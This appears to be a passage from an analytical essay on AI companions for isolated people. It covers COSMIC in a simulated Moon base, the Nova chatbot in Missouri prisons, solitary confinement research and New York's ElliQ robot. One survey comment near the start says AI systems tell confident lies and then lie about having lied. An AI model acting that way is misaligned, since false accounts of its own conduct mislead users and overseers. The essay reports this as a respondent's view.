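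Researchers have mostly asked crew members about machinery. Anderson sent a survey to 123 people in NASA's offices for astronauts and analogue astronauts, and 25 completed it. Most had experience of simulated missions, and about three in ten had been to space. They considered how much control an AI should have in four situations, from routine checks to a hole in the hull. Nobody favoured fully autonomous decisions, and in most situations the most popular choice was an assistant that carries out commands under supervision. Nearly all wanted people always to be able to overrule the AI, and up to 84%, depending on the situation, wanted it to explain its decisions fully. All 25 wanted to help develop and train the system they would use.

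The margin of error would be about 18 percentage points if the 25 respondents were a random sample, but they chose to reply. More importantly, none of the four situations involved loneliness, a quarrel or a bad night. The survey therefore doesn't show whether astronauts would like a companion.

A few of the written comments concern trust. One respondent complained that AI systems tell confident lies and then lie about having lied, and said a human crewmate who behaved that way would lose their place on the flight early in training. The same person argued that people who make mistakes usually feel bad and try to improve, whereas a model can only imitate the feeling. Another respondent thought crews could learn to trust AI gradually by seeing how it makes decisions in simulated missions. A third wanted the AI to know their strengths and point out their blind spots. This would be useful in a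 confidant, but a developer who wants people to enjoy the product has some reason to leave it out.

The interviews by Bensch and colleagues bear more directly on companionship. Most of the 15 interviewees preferred a neutral, logical assistant, particularly in an emergency, and many were uneasy about machines that imitate people too closely. One engineer disliked the idea of an assistant that reads his heart rate and speaks soothingly when he is stressed ("That feels wrong to me"), though he thought he might get used to it. Others were more open to an assistant with some warmth, and several wanted users to choose its manner, since some people enjoy constant jokes and others want plain instructions.

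The researchers quote objections to humanlike machines from two engineers and a machine-learning scientist, but none from the three astronauts. The interviews lasted about half an hour and took place in a quiet room at ESA's astronaut centre in Cologne. An engineer who finds simulated sympathy creepy there might find it more or less so after eight months in a small habitat.

### How COSMIC works

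Researchers at the University of Kent and King's College London built a companion of the kind those engineers disliked. COSMIC (Companion System for Mission Interaction and Communication) has a humanlike face and responds to users' emotions. *COSMIC* (Xygkou-Tsiamoulou, Covaci and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's design and a first test with analogue astronauts, people who take part in simulated space missions, at LunAres, a simulated Moon base in Poland.

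A language model writes COSMIC's replies. A diffusion model, a type of AI that generates images, animates a face on a screen, matching its expression and posture to the emotional tone of the conversation. Short-term memory keeps each session coherent, while long-term memory stores mission events and personal matters the user has mentioned, so COSMIC can ask on day nine about an argument from day four. The researchers expect this "shared history" to build trust. COSMIC can also lead a meditation, play relaxing media or guide the user through the steps of a simulated spacewalk.

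To protect privacy, the researchers replace names in the transcripts with pseudonyms and delete the sound recordings. This may not hide much in a small crew, because anyone who was there could work out who had complained about whom. The researchers also emphasise that COSMIC is no substitute for professional care.

The paper is less clear about who starts the conversations. Its introduction calls COSMIC a proactive companion, but its ethics section says that the system will not probe and that users will take the lead. An assistant that asks about yesterday's quarrel may be helpful, but it may also bother someone who wants an evening of silence, especially if crewmates keep bringing up the quarrel too.

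The full plan is for up to 30 people to use COSMIC for at least 20 minutes a day during 14-day missions. Because the researchers require this minimum, the study can't show whether people would choose to use the system on their own. The researchers will compare the results with older data from the University of Central Florida, which are meant to represent missions without an AI companion. They plan to measure loneliness, stress, mood, sleep, heart rhythm and crew cohesion, and to interview participants afterwards.

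### COSMIC's pilot results

Loneliness and stress both fell in the pilot. The table gives average scores, with standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) in brackets.

| Measure | Before mission | After mission | Change | Standardised change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (UCLA scale) | 40.4 (5.1) | 36.6 (4.8) | −3.8 | 0.77 |
| Perceived stress | 18.4 (3.2) | 17.0 (2.9) | −1.4 | 0.46 |

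The last column, which is not in the paper, divides each fall by the pooled standard deviation (the square root of the average of the two squared standard deviations). For loneliness, this is 3.8 divided by about 4.95, or 0.77. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one, so the fall in loneliness looks substantial and the fall in stress more modest.

The pilot had no control group, so neither the fall in stress nor the fall in loneliness can be attributed to COSMIC. People may be nervous before entering the habitat and relieved when they leave, which would reduce stress with or without a chatbot. Loneliness might have fallen because the participants had just spent two weeks with people who shared their enthusiasm for space. They also knew that COSMIC was meant to help them, which may have influenced their answers.

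A concurrent control group would help to separate these explanations. If similar crews had lived at LunAres in the same months without COSMIC, and their loneliness had fallen by 3 points, COSMIC could account for less than one of the 3.8 points. It might be better still to give the control crews an assistant that helps with tasks but doesn't offer company, so that both groups had a new device. The older Florida data are a weaker substitute because those crews may have differed in selection, workload or accommodation, and the pilot report doesn't include their scores.

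The paper also doesn't state how many people took part in the pilot, but its other figures suggest five. Participants rated COSMIC on 16 qualities, such as "warm" and "creepy", and all 16 average ratings are multiples of 0.2, as they must be when five people give whole-number answers. The standard deviations are also consistent with five participants.

With only five people, chance could explain much of the change in loneliness. The uncertainty depends on how closely each person's two scores are correlated, which the paper doesn't report. If the correlation were .73, the figure for the UCLA scale over a year, the 95% interval for the change would run from a fall of about 8.3 points to a rise of about 0.7, so the pilot result is compatible with a large improvement or none. With 30 people and the same averages, the interval would run from a fall of about 5.2 points to a fall of about 2.4. A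 stronger correlation would also narrow the interval, but even a precise estimate would not show that COSMIC caused the change.

Users did not find COSMIC very exciting. On a questionnaire that runs from −3 to +3, they gave it −0.20 for stimulation and −0.45 for novelty. People who already use chatbots at home may see little new in another one. Users found COSMIC easy to understand (1.45), but its overall appeal was close to neutral (0.10). On the separate ratings, it scored 4.40 for friendliness but only 2.20 for warmth and 1.40 for seeming real. Xygkou-Tsiamoulou and colleagues count sociability, which averaged 2.85, among its strengths. The paper doesn't state the top of the scale, but 2.85 would be below the middle of a five-point or seven-point scale.

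Two participants, a large share if there were only five, also recorded what the paper calls severely elevated mood early in the mission. The researchers suggest that the two were adjusting to isolation. They may be right, but without a comparison group it's impossible to tell whether the habitat, the companion or something else was the cause.

Another limit is that the mission lasted only 14 days. The Concordia crew had completed their first assessment by about that point, and they grew lonelier over the following months. Two weeks is also far too short to test a companion against the disputed third-quarter phenomenon, which the paper cites as a problem for isolated crews. Relief over two weeks may not last, and in other chatbot experiments it has often been short-lived.

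The team has since expanded its plans. A conference abstract with the same title, *COSMIC* (2026), describes a 12-month study of 60 analogue astronauts who use the system for 30 minutes a day. The abstract reports that conversations grew longer over time and that participants felt less isolated, but it gives no figures and mentions no control group. Longer conversations could mean that participants found COSMIC more useful as it gathered more information about them, or that they were talking less to their crewmates. Data on the hours the crew spent together would help to settle this, and the cohesion scores included in the original study plan might too, but neither the pilot report nor the abstract gives either measure.

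### What virtual reality studies add

Most evidence on using technology to lift the mood of isolated crews concerns virtual reality. Sharp and colleagues screened 3,390 records and found 19 eligible studies, all of virtual reality rather than AI. Wukong and COSMIC came too late for their search, and CIMON's demonstrations would not have qualified because they did not measure mood. None of the 19 studies involved astronauts or took place in space, and none was a proper randomized trial. Eight involved people living in isolation, at a military base or in simulated missions. The rest took place in laboratories, mainly with students, university staff and members of the public.

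The four studies most relevant to companionship tested ANSIBLE, a virtual world designed to keep space crews in touch with family and friends. Researchers tried it in HI-SEAS, a series of simulated Mars missions in Hawaii in which every message to or from the outside took 20 minutes to arrive. They asked crew members to use ANSIBLE for 45 minutes three times a week, and crew members could also make recordings for people at home whenever they liked. Those who used it felt closer to family and friends, and more satisfied with the contact, than those who used ordinary messages. But each study had only six participants, and Sharp and colleagues could not tell how much data was missing from several of them.

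The original plan for ANSIBLE also included a virtual assistant that would chat with crew members and monitor their wellbeing. The later papers don't explain what became of it, so it's unclear whether it contributed to the results. They report a benefit from a system that carried messages between real people. An AI companion could do some of the same work, for instance by helping a tired crew member record a message home or reminding her that her son's exam was yesterday. COSMIC's published results don't show whether it did anything like this.

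One of the larger studies suggests that such technology helps most when people have little else to do. Its participants watched virtual nature scenes either in HI-SEAS or at a Canadian military base. The HI-SEAS crews found the scenes more beneficial than the soldiers did. Each crew of six shared cramped quarters, in some cases for a year, and had to put on spacesuits to go outdoors. The military base had up to 120 residents, a cinema and a gym, and participants there lost interest and preferred other ways to relax. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the amenities may not fully explain the result.

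In another HI-SEAS study, crew members had access to virtual reality headsets for several months. The researchers supplied relaxing scenery, but when the crew could choose, they downloaded games to play with one another.

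## Solitary confinement and Nova, a chatbot for prisoners

Unlike the crew in Hawaii, who used their headsets to play games with one another, prisoners in solitary confinement have nobody to play with and did not volunteer. Wilkins, in *What Are the Ethics of Strapping VR Headsets on Inmates*, puts their number in the United States at more than 122,000. Companies now sell conversational AI to prisons and to prisoners' families. One such product is Nova, a chatbot that prisoners in Missouri can reach by telephone or text message. Two people have published first-hand accounts of Nova, but neither wrote about using it in solitary confinement, so the case for using an assistant there has to rest on research into isolation and on argument.

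### What isolation did to prisoners at Pelican Bay

In 1983 the psychiatrist Stuart Grassian described 14 prisoners who had developed symptoms in solitary confinement, and argued that they formed a distinct syndrome. *Mental health issues long term solitary and supermax confinement* (Haney, 2003) lists the syndrome's features, including severe anxiety, oversensitivity to sights and sounds, hallucinations, poor memory, paranoia and violent or self-destructive outbursts. *Psychiatric Effects of Solitary Confinement* (Grassian, 2006) also discusses effects on more psychologically resilient prisoners.

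In the early 1990s, the psychologist Craig Haney interviewed 100 randomly chosen prisoners to find out how common such symptoms were. They were held in the isolation unit at Pelican Bay, a remote state prison in northern California. According to Haney (2015), an expert report for prisoners suing the state, people in the unit spent about 22 and a half hours a day in cells of about 80 square feet. They saw visitors only through glass, and for most of the unit's history they could not make personal calls. Equal Justice Initiative's *Solitary Confinement Leads to “Social Death”* quotes a man who had been in solitary for 24 years. When he got a 15-minute call after his father died, he realised that he no longer knew his relatives' voices.

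The table compares some of Haney's results with two surveys of the American public and a 1988 study of 31 prisoners in protective custody. Those prisoners also lived apart from the rest of the prison, but many people in protective custody asked to be placed there.

| Symptom | General public | Protective custody | Pelican Bay isolation unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 45% | 84% | 91% |
| Trouble sleeping | 17% | 61% | 84% |
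| Sense of impending breakdown | 8% | 48% | 70% |
| Chronic depression | 24% | 77% | 77% |
| Hallucinations | 2% | 42% | 41% |

The prisoners in the unit were clearly distressed. But the table has no column for prisoners in ordinary housing, who may also be anxious and sleep badly, so it can't show how much of the distress came from isolation. Haney also relied on what prisoners told him, in interviews he collected for an earlier lawsuit over conditions in the unit.

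In 2013 Haney interviewed seven of the original hundred who were in the unit that year. All seven still reported anxiety, trouble sleeping and social withdrawal, though he had thought they might have grown used to isolation. None reported hallucinations. Since the first interviews, a court had ordered the prison to move mentally ill people out of the unit, which may explain the difference.

Prisoners' social withdrawal could affect both whether they use an assistant and whether it helps them. Although they had little company, 83% of the original sample reported withdrawing from others. One of the seven told Haney that he no longer took calls from outside, because feelings about his family distracted him from surviving. Another became irritated when anyone spoke to him or called his name. Such a man might refuse an assistant altogether, or he might find it easier than a person, because it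 would bring no bad news from home and he could stop halfway through a conversation without offending anyone. Using it could then keep him in practice at talking, or it could make it easier for him to give up contact with people entirely. Haney's interviews don't show which would happen.

### How much of the harm comes from isolation itself

Haney wrote in 2003 that every published study of involuntary isolation lasting more than ten days had found psychological harm. In 2010 the Colorado prison system published a year-long study that found little harm. *Supermax hell on earth or not so bad* (2011) describes the immediate criticism of that study. The psychiatrist Terry Kupers said the researchers had played down episodes of psychosis and suicidal behaviour because they judged that the prisoners were already damaged before they arrived. Grassian pointed to the prison's own records, which showed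 63 incidents of suicidal or self-destructive behaviour for every 100 prisoners in solitary and 9 for every 100 in the general population. A few people who hurt themselves repeatedly could account for many of these incidents.

The Colorado study also had a weak comparison group. Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2020), in *Shedding Light on "the Hole"*, explain that both groups were waiting in disciplinary cells when the study began, so even the prisoners who later returned to ordinary housing had just been isolated. An earlier review still drew 48% to 67% of its results on psychological symptoms from this study. In their own analysis, Luigi and colleagues used only the first three months of the Colorado data and gave the study no more weight than the others.

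A pooled analysis of five studies covering 4,517 prisoners found that those who had been in solitary had worse symptoms than other prisoners by 0.45 standard deviations (95% interval 0.29 to 0.61). If symptom scores follow a bell curve, the average prisoner from solitary was worse off than about two-thirds of the comparison group. The differences were slightly smaller for mood (0.41), hostility (0.38) and psychotic symptoms (0.35).

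Because all the comparison groups were prisoners, ordinary imprisonment can't explain these differences. Part of the explanation might be that prisoners who are already ill are more likely to be put in solitary. *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* (Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2025) found that prisoners with a mental disorder had 1.23 times the odds of being isolated as a punishment, possibly because officers mistake symptoms for disobedience. However, when Luigi and colleagues left out a study whose participants were all mentally ill, the difference between solitary and ordinary housing rose to 0.51. So prisoners with a known illness don't account for the whole effect, although undiagnosed ones could still contribute.

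Solitary confinement may harm prisoners partly by preventing recovery. In a Danish study that lasted about three months, depression and anxiety eased among ordinary prisoners but not among those in solitary. In a Canadian study that followed people for up to two months, however, both groups improved. Luigi and colleagues rate both studies as moderate quality, and neither study controlled for other differences between the groups.

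Giguère and colleagues cite a study of 134,188 people in New York City's jails in which disciplinary confinement was associated with about ten times the odds of self-harm. Some of these people may have hurt themselves to get out of the cell, which would be stronger evidence of how unbearable they found it than of mental illness. In a study of 229,274 people released from prison, those who had been in solitary were 1.78 times as likely to die by suicide within a year.

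Besides company, solitary confinement takes away work, classes and most choices, and in some prisons the cell light stays on all night. A 1982 study led by Peter Suedfeld suggested that prisoners may mind hostile staff as much as isolation. It found prisoners in solitary no more depressed or anxious than others, though longer spells were associated with more hostility. Luigi and colleagues rate this evidence as low quality. Haney thought that a cellmate at Pelican Bay could make things worse, because two people who share a small cell nearly all day get on each other's nerves. The Concordia crew had the same problem, even with far more room.

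An assistant could therefore help with only part of the problem. It might relieve boredom and give a prisoner something to talk to, but it can't let them out of the cell or make officers treat them civilly.

### Meaningful human contact under the Mandela Rules

The UN's Nelson Mandela Rules forbid solitary confinement that is indefinite or lasts more than 15 consecutive days. They allow shorter periods only in exceptional cases, as a last resort and subject to independent review. The rules are not a treaty, so governments can ignore them more easily, but courts and legislatures draw on them.

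The 15-day limit follows a conclusion by the UN Special Rapporteur on torture, cited by Haney, that longer isolation can amount to torture. Research has not shown that harm begins on day 15. Luigi and colleagues could not work out how harm grows with time, because many studies did not record how long people had spent in solitary.

The rules' 22-hour definition depends on "meaningful human contact", which they don't define. A group of experts had used a similar idea in the 2007 Istanbul Statement, where they wrote that the central harm of solitary confinement is that it reduces meaningful social contact to a level too low to sustain health.

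Essex Paper 3, which came out of a 2016 meeting of experts at the University of Essex, defines "meaningful human contact" more fully. The contact must be face to face, without physical barriers, and more than fleeting. It must allow empathetic communication, and it can't consist only of prison routine, criminal investigation or necessary medical care. An officer passing a tray through the door doesn't meet this standard, and neither do prisoners shouting to one another through the walls.

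An assistant meets some of these requirements. A conversation with it can last longer than an officer's stop at the door, is separate from the prison's routine, and may feel empathetic. But it involves no other human and isn't face to face. A phone call to a sister also fails the face-to-face requirement, but is obviously worth having. If contact is meant to protect health, someone might likewise propose relaxing the requirement that it be human, provided that the assistant protected health as well as a person would.

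The evidence so far doesn't show that it would. Even if it did, human contact can also bring a prisoner outside help. A chaplain who sits with him can see that he has lost weight or has bruises on his arms, and can tell somebody outside. His sister can find him a lawyer. An assistant has only the information he gives it, and the company and the prison decide whether it can alert anyone.

A prisoner who gets two and a half hours of meaningful human contact a day is not in solitary confinement under the rules. If talking to a machine counted as such contact, a prison could leave him alone in his cell with a chatbot for years without reaching the 15-day limit.

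### Two accounts of Nova

CJ Jones was a year old when his father, Charles Jones Sr., went to prison. In The Marshall Project's *My Dad Is in Prison*, Jones recalls that his father used to ring from prison in Missouri and ask him to look things up, such as the progress of a bill. Jones began typing the questions into ChatGPT and reading out the answers, then realised he was adding nothing. So he built a chatbot that his father could add as a contact on his prison tablet. His father first tried it in 2024. The tablet comes from Securus, one of two companies that dominate prison communications in the United States.

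Prisoners message Nova as they would any other contact, and the software replies automatically. If the answer involves a picture, such as one of an old Corvette, Nova describes it in words, as Jones used to do on the telephone. Prisoners can also talk to Nova by telephone. Jones has since turned the project into a for-profit company, Beyond Bars AI.

Jeshua Noel, a prisoner at Farmington Correctional Center in Missouri, tried the telephone version and wrote about it for Prison Journalism Project (2026). Callers dial a number through the Securus system, give their name, state and prison number, and get ten free minutes a month. Noel first asked how tall kangaroos are, and was struck by Nova's natural pauses and "ums". Noel's roommate, who was about to go home, asked about jobs and the cost of living in Kansas City, and planned to call again for a mock interview.

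Noel then rang back with a personal problem. When talking to people, Noel tends to adjust to their reactions, and sometimes ends up saying something quite different from what was meant. Confiding in other prisoners is also risky, because what they hear gets repeated. Noel found Nova's advice generic but helpful, and most valued the chance to talk without being judged. The technician at Concordia might want an assistant for much the same reason.

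Jones describes a benefit to the family. His father used to ring, ask him to look something up and hang up. Jones had never lived with his father and wanted the calls to feel less like business. Now when his father rings, "he wants to talk to me." They discuss the news, and his father tells stories about his own life.

Counting calls may not show whether Nova supplements human contact in this family. The father may well make fewer calls now, since some of his old ones were just a request and a goodbye. A researcher could record that as a loss of human contact, even though the son would say in an interview that they had become closer. Researchers testing assistants would need to ask what people talk about as well as how often they talk.

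Both accounts are anecdotes. Jones owns the company, and his father doesn't give his own view. Noel's experience with Nova lasted about ten minutes. Neither account describes solitary confinement, since Noel had a roommate and Jones's father had friends he could show the chatbot to. Someone in an isolation unit may not be able to reach Nova at all if the prison restricts calls and tablets there.

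### What ten free minutes cost

Noel's final question was about bankruptcy. Nova had given warnings when five minutes and two minutes remained, but it still stopped mid-sentence when the time ran out.

Callers must use their own telephone minutes to reach Nova, so even the free minutes cost them money. Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring* reports that federal regulators voted to raise the maximum rate in state prisons from a planned 6 cents a minute to 11. At 11 cents, a ten-minute call to Nova would cost $1.10. In *The System Will Choose Security Over Humanity Every Time*, Eiger, Migineishvili and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 former prisoners and five relatives in Washington State, one of whom remembered wages of about 20 cents an hour. At that wage, a prisoner would have to work about five and a half hours to pay for the call. Rates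 and wages in Missouri may differ.

Someone outside can sponsor a prisoner for $25 a month or $250 a year. Sponsorship provides 60 minutes of conversation a month, unlimited messages and a "family dashboard", Noel explains in Prison Journalism Project. If the prisoner only makes calls, the monthly plan works out at about 42 cents a minute, on top of the telephone charge. At 11 cents a minute, the same $25 would pay for nearly four hours of ordinary calls home. A family with little money may have to choose between sponsorship and calls home, so the price alone could cause an assistant to displace human contact.

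Other charges make that choice harder. One former prisoner told Eiger and colleagues that messages to relatives cost 50 cents each. Another said that deductions from money sent in by relatives had risen from 35% to 55%. A competing service, described in Outmate AI's *Ai email support for the incarcerated*, sells families packages of replies and uses one credit for each message it answers.

Messages to and from people outside can also be slow. In the same interviews, a former prisoner said that an email could sit in the prison mailroom for days without the sender knowing. Prison Policy Initiative's *SMH* notes that relatives have to log in to the supplier's website to read prisoners' messages. A prisoner who has waited days for a reply may well find it easier to ring Nova.

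Charging by the minute or by the reply may be tolerable for casual questions, but it would be dangerous for someone in an isolation cell who calls at night because he is thinking of killing himself. The assistant would have to stay on the call or transfer him to a person, whether or not anyone had paid.

Nova's users in Missouri may also lose access to it. *Why Missouri's Switch in Prison Tablet Companies Worries Users* (Scott, 2026) reports that the state is negotiating to replace Securus with ViaPath, its main rival. The prison department expects most media, but not games, to move to the new tablets, but had not settled the details by November 2026. Antwann Johnson, a prisoner Scott interviewed, said that people in his prison use games as therapy. Prisoners might keep Nova if ViaPath gives them access to it, but they don't choose the supplier.

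### Who else can hear

Noel liked that Nova would not spread gossip around the yard. But Securus, the prison's contractor, can probably record and scan conversations with Nova, which runs over the same telephone and messaging system as prisoners' calls. Securus records those calls, and in 2023 it began using them to build AI models, according to Prison Phone Justice. It trained one on seven years of calls from Texas prisons. The models search for signs of crime, including crimes that people are only contemplating, and flag them for staff. The company's president says they can also analyse video calls, texts and emails.

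Prisoners have little choice about this. One former prisoner told Eiger and colleagues that "consent is implied" if you want a call, an email or music. Another kept censoring her internet searches after release because she was unsure what she was allowed to do. The Marshall Project (2025) reports that advocates raise similar objections to opaque data collection as prisons and jails adopt AI tools.

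A prisoner who discusses his defence with Nova could give prosecutors evidence to use against him. Noel first saw Nova advertised in the prison's law library and lists legal work among its uses. Pullen, a law student at Berkeley, points out that prosecutors can use transcripts of non-confidential calls as evidence at trial. Securus has faced lawsuits for recording even calls between prisoners and their lawyers. Transcription software can also invent speech, which a study cited by Pullen found in about 1% of transcriptions by one leading program.

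Confiding in a monitored assistant could lengthen a prisoner's time in solitary. At Pelican Bay, 61% of Haney's original sample reported violent fantasies. A prisoner needs to be able to tell somebody about such a symptom, but software that searches for crimes prisoners are contemplating might flag him as a threat. One of the men Haney met again in 2013 had been in the unit since 1989 as a suspected gang member. He said staff treated anything he did as further evidence of gang activity.

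Sponsorship could expose a prisoner's conversations with Nova to his family. If the family dashboard shows what he has said, he can't complain to Nova about them in private.

### A chatbot booth and virtual reality headsets

Some products are meant for prisons rather than families. Yael Eiger photographed one called AIDA at a trade show for prison and police officials. UW News' *Why the technology used by incarcerated people is 'inefficient, unusable, frustrating'* (2026) describes it as a booth where prisoners talk to an AI chatbot instead of caseworkers. Everyone may gain if AIDA answers routine questions and caseworkers spend the time they save with prisoners, but if the prison then employs fewer caseworkers, that is the plainest form of substitution by the provider.

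Prisons that are short of staff have a reason to try conversational AI. The Marshall Project quotes an advocate of AI in prisons, who is starting a business to make robots for them: "Why not let the robot do it?" She argues that staff could then concentrate on harder work, and says California is losing prison staff at a record rate. The incentive may be especially strong in isolation units, where officers have to restrain people every time they move them. The account of AIDA doesn't place it in such a unit.

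People in solitary confinement at Corcoran State Prison in California have already used virtual reality. Officers take them from their 6-by-11-foot cells to a metal cage no bigger than a telephone booth and chain them to a seat. Volunteers from Creative Acts, a charity that runs arts programmes in prisons, then fit them with headsets that show scenes such as a walk through Paris or a rickshaw ride in Thailand. One participant, Daniel Garcia, said the sessions helped people recognise what triggered their reactions to past trauma.

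Creative Acts reports that infractions by people in solitary fell from 735 to 1 after the programme began. It also told Wilkins that the prison had shortened many solitary terms as a result, and that the programme had helped to close one of four isolation buildings. However, the prison system gave no dates for the figures. If the 735 infractions occurred over a year and the single infraction over a week, the weekly average fell from about 14 to 1. The number of people in solitary may also have fallen.

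Even if participants did improve, the headsets might have contributed little. Participants also left their cells and spent time with visiting volunteers, which is rare in solitary confinement. Creative Acts would have to send volunteers without headsets to some prisoners to separate the two effects. A prisoner using a chatbot alone in his cell would have neither the time out of the cell nor the visitors.

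### Is something better than nothing?

The argument for offering an assistant in solitary confinement has four premises:

1. People in solitary suffer because they have nobody to talk to.
2. An assistant would relieve some of that suffering.
3. They can't have human contact instead.
4. The assistant would not do enough harm to outweigh the relief.

If all four are true, it would be cruel to withhold one.

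The suffering is well established, though some of it comes from idleness and mistreatment. An assistant could plausibly relieve it, but this is untested. Noel felt better for being heard, and loneliness fell among the people who used COSMIC in the simulated Moon base, but they had company and knew when they would leave. One man at Pelican Bay told Haney that his unit was like Chernobyl, where the radiation would make him sick even if he had food and a television. An assistant might likewise make the days pass more easily while isolation continued to harm the prisoner.

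Whether the assistant would do more harm than good depends on its cost and privacy. It might leave a prisoner worse off if it is monitored and uses up the family's money for phone calls, but a free and confidential assistant would be hard to object to on these grounds.

The claim that human contact is unavailable causes the most trouble, because the prison could allow the contact that the prisoner can't get. Nobody can send a visitor to Concordia in July, but a prison can let a man eat with others or ring his sister, and it chooses not to. Comparing the assistant with nothing is therefore fair when the person offering it has no power over the prison. Jones can't let his father out, so he only needs to ask whether Nova is better than no Nova. A warden has to compare the assistant with the human contact that the same money and staff could provide.

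Critics also object that relieving prisoners' distress may help an abusive practice survive. A spokesperson for the Prison Policy Initiative told Wilkins that such technology can "barely blunt the edge" of the harm, and that the country needs to send fewer people to prison. A prison could cite an assistant as evidence that its isolation cells are now humane. Prisoners might also complain less, and lawyers would have less evidence of distress to show a court. Such evidence was important in the Pelican Bay lawsuit, for which Haney wrote his report. In the 2015 settlement, California agreed to stop isolating people indefinitely merely for belonging to a gang.

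Events at Corcoran may suggest the opposite. If Creative Acts is right, calmer behaviour gave officials a reason to return people to ordinary housing. Comfort might therefore slow reform or speed it up, and one charity's account isn't enough to show which is more common.

Even if comfort does slow reform, withholding an assistant would make the man in the cell suffer, without asking him, for a benefit that other people might receive years later. Campaigners don't demand that prisons remove books and radios from isolation cells to make the misery easier to prove in court. Prisoners may decide to give up comforts for a cause, as those at Pelican Bay did when they went on hunger strike, but that is their decision. This seems a good reason not to deny anyone an assistant as a tactic, though it doesn't justify prisons treating the assistant as a replacement for people.

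In *A Human Right against Social Deprivation* (2013), the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee argues that everyone has a right not to be left persistently without minimally adequate opportunities for decent human contact. Long-term solitary confinement is one of her main examples. On this view, a prison that gives a prisoner a chatbot he may enjoy still owes him human contact.

Because the right is to opportunities, a prisoner can turn them down. A man who could see visitors but would rather spend the afternoon with Nova has not been wronged. The men who told Haney they wanted to be left alone are in a different position, because they came to want this after decades with almost no contact. A prison could not reasonably use that preference to justify offering them nothing else.

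Brownlee also considers the objection that such a right would cost too much. This objection is weak in prisons, because solitary confinement costs more than twice as much as ordinary housing, according to Luigi and colleagues. A state that moved people out of isolation might have money left over for visits.

In her later book, *Being Sure of Each Other*, Brownlee argues that people also have a right to the means of sustaining others. An assistant can't help a prisoner with this, because it doesn't need anything from him. Jones is now the age at which his father went to prison, and when his father rings, Jones asks whether the same things happened to him at that age.

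## ElliQ in the homes of older New Yorkers

New York State gives isolated older people ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot, for free. Unlike a prison, the state does not restrict these people's contact with others. Its Office for the Aging (NYSOFA) also supports visitors, day centres and regular phone calls, so it could use the robot either to add to human contact or to replace it. The office credits ElliQ with a "95% reduction in loneliness", but the figure is much less impressive given its source.

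### A robot that speaks first

Intuition Robotics, an Israeli company, has sold ElliQ since 2022. The robot is about the size of a table lamp and comes with a tablet for pictures, games and video calls. It has no face, but its upper part swivels towards the user and lights up when it talks. People who buy their own pay $250 to enrol and $60 a month, according to AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*.

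Unlike most voice assistants, ElliQ starts conversations without waiting for a command. Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024), in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, explain that it uses a camera and a microphone to sense when to speak. Software then chooses a remark or an activity to suggest, based on the time of day and the user's interests, apparent mood and responses to earlier suggestions. The robot also remembers what people tell it. Dena Divelbiss, a widow in Maryland, told AARP that it asks how she slept and knows her cat's name, Una.

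ElliQ can also place calls. *She was overwhelmed with loneliness after losing her husband of 65 years* (Fry, 2023) describes Dorothy Elicati, an 84-year-old widow who lives alone north of New York City. When Elicati fell in her television room, ElliQ heard her call out and rang her neighbour, then her daughter in another state. She was shaken but unhurt. The maker warns that ElliQ does not call emergency services automatically (*Lonely New York Seniors Turn To Talking Robots For Company*, Hoodline, 2026), so it is no substitute for an alarm.

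ElliQ sometimes steers people towards human company. Monica Perez told it that she felt "blue" because her friends lived so far away. According to The Star's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024), ElliQ asked what she missed about seeing them and reminded her that she could arrange to meet them online. If Perez then rang a friend, the robot supplemented her human contact.

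A robot that speaks first can also irritate people. Broadbent and colleagues report that some users were surprised or annoyed that the robot prompted them several times a day. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites other studies in which older people found such robots rude, intrusive, patronising or a threat to their independence. Even Elicati, who says she loves ElliQ, gets frustrated that it interrupts her conversations with other people whenever somebody says its name.

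*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends that robots which start conversations announce what they are about to do, let people opt out, and hand over to a human when the software's confidence is low. A robot could also speak less often after a few refusals and keep quiet when there is a visitor, but it would need to tell annoyance from illness. If a woman who normally chats at breakfast hasn't answered all day, the robot has a good reason to ask whether it should ring her daughter.

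The company decides how often ElliQ speaks, and it adjusted the frequency after trying the robot with about 200 people in California and Florida in 2018 and 2019. Broadbent and colleagues also report that the company measures a user's "trust" in the robot by how often, how regularly, how deeply and in how many ways the person uses it. A woman who talks to ElliQ all afternoon because she is miserable would score higher on trust than one who takes her tablets when it reminds her and goes out to lunch. A developer who tried to increase trust by this measure would mostly be increasing use.

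### Who received one

NYSOFA announced the programme in May 2022 and let case managers in its 59 county agencies choose the recipients. In Dutchess County, case managers assess how lonely and isolated a person is and consult any caregivers, according to WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors*. They turn down people with Alzheimer's disease or other dementia. Other states may be less strict, since Divelbiss, who has early-onset Alzheimer's, received her ElliQ through a Maryland agency.

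Recipients also need electricity, a stable internet connection and reasonable English, the only language the robot spoke as of March 2026. Innovate LI's *As lonely seniors multiply … robotics to the rescue?* quotes the head of a Long Island service for older people, who says that many of them can't get or afford fast internet and that some fear the device would spy on them. The programme may therefore miss some very isolated people, such as those who speak only Cantonese and have never been online.

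Published counts of the robots are hard to reconcile. *NYSOFA's Rollout of AI Companion Robot ElliQ Shows 95% Reduction in Loneliness* (NYSOFA and Intuition Robotics, August 2023) described a pilot bringing ElliQ to more than 800 New Yorkers, but Fry reported the next month that just over 300 had received one. Fortune (2023) put the total at 750 by December. Intuition Robotics' chief executive, Dor Skuler, said it was roughly 900 by mid-2024, and Hoodline gave the same figure in March 2026, with more people on waiting lists. Growth seems to have stalled, although the company resets returned robots and sends them to new users, so more than 900 people may have had one. The state has placed about one robot for every 4,000 of its roughly 3.56 million residents aged 65 or over.

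### What the 95% figure means

The 95% figure is the share of users who reported a benefit, not the size of the fall in their loneliness, so someone who felt slightly less lonely would count the same as someone who had stopped being lonely. NYSOFA's director, Greg Olsen, told Fry that 95% of users reported a reduction in loneliness. The Star quotes the agency's report as stating that 95% of users call the robots "helpful in reducing loneliness and improving well-being". A 95% fall would be impossible on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, where scores range from 20 to 80 and the largest possible fall is therefore 75%.

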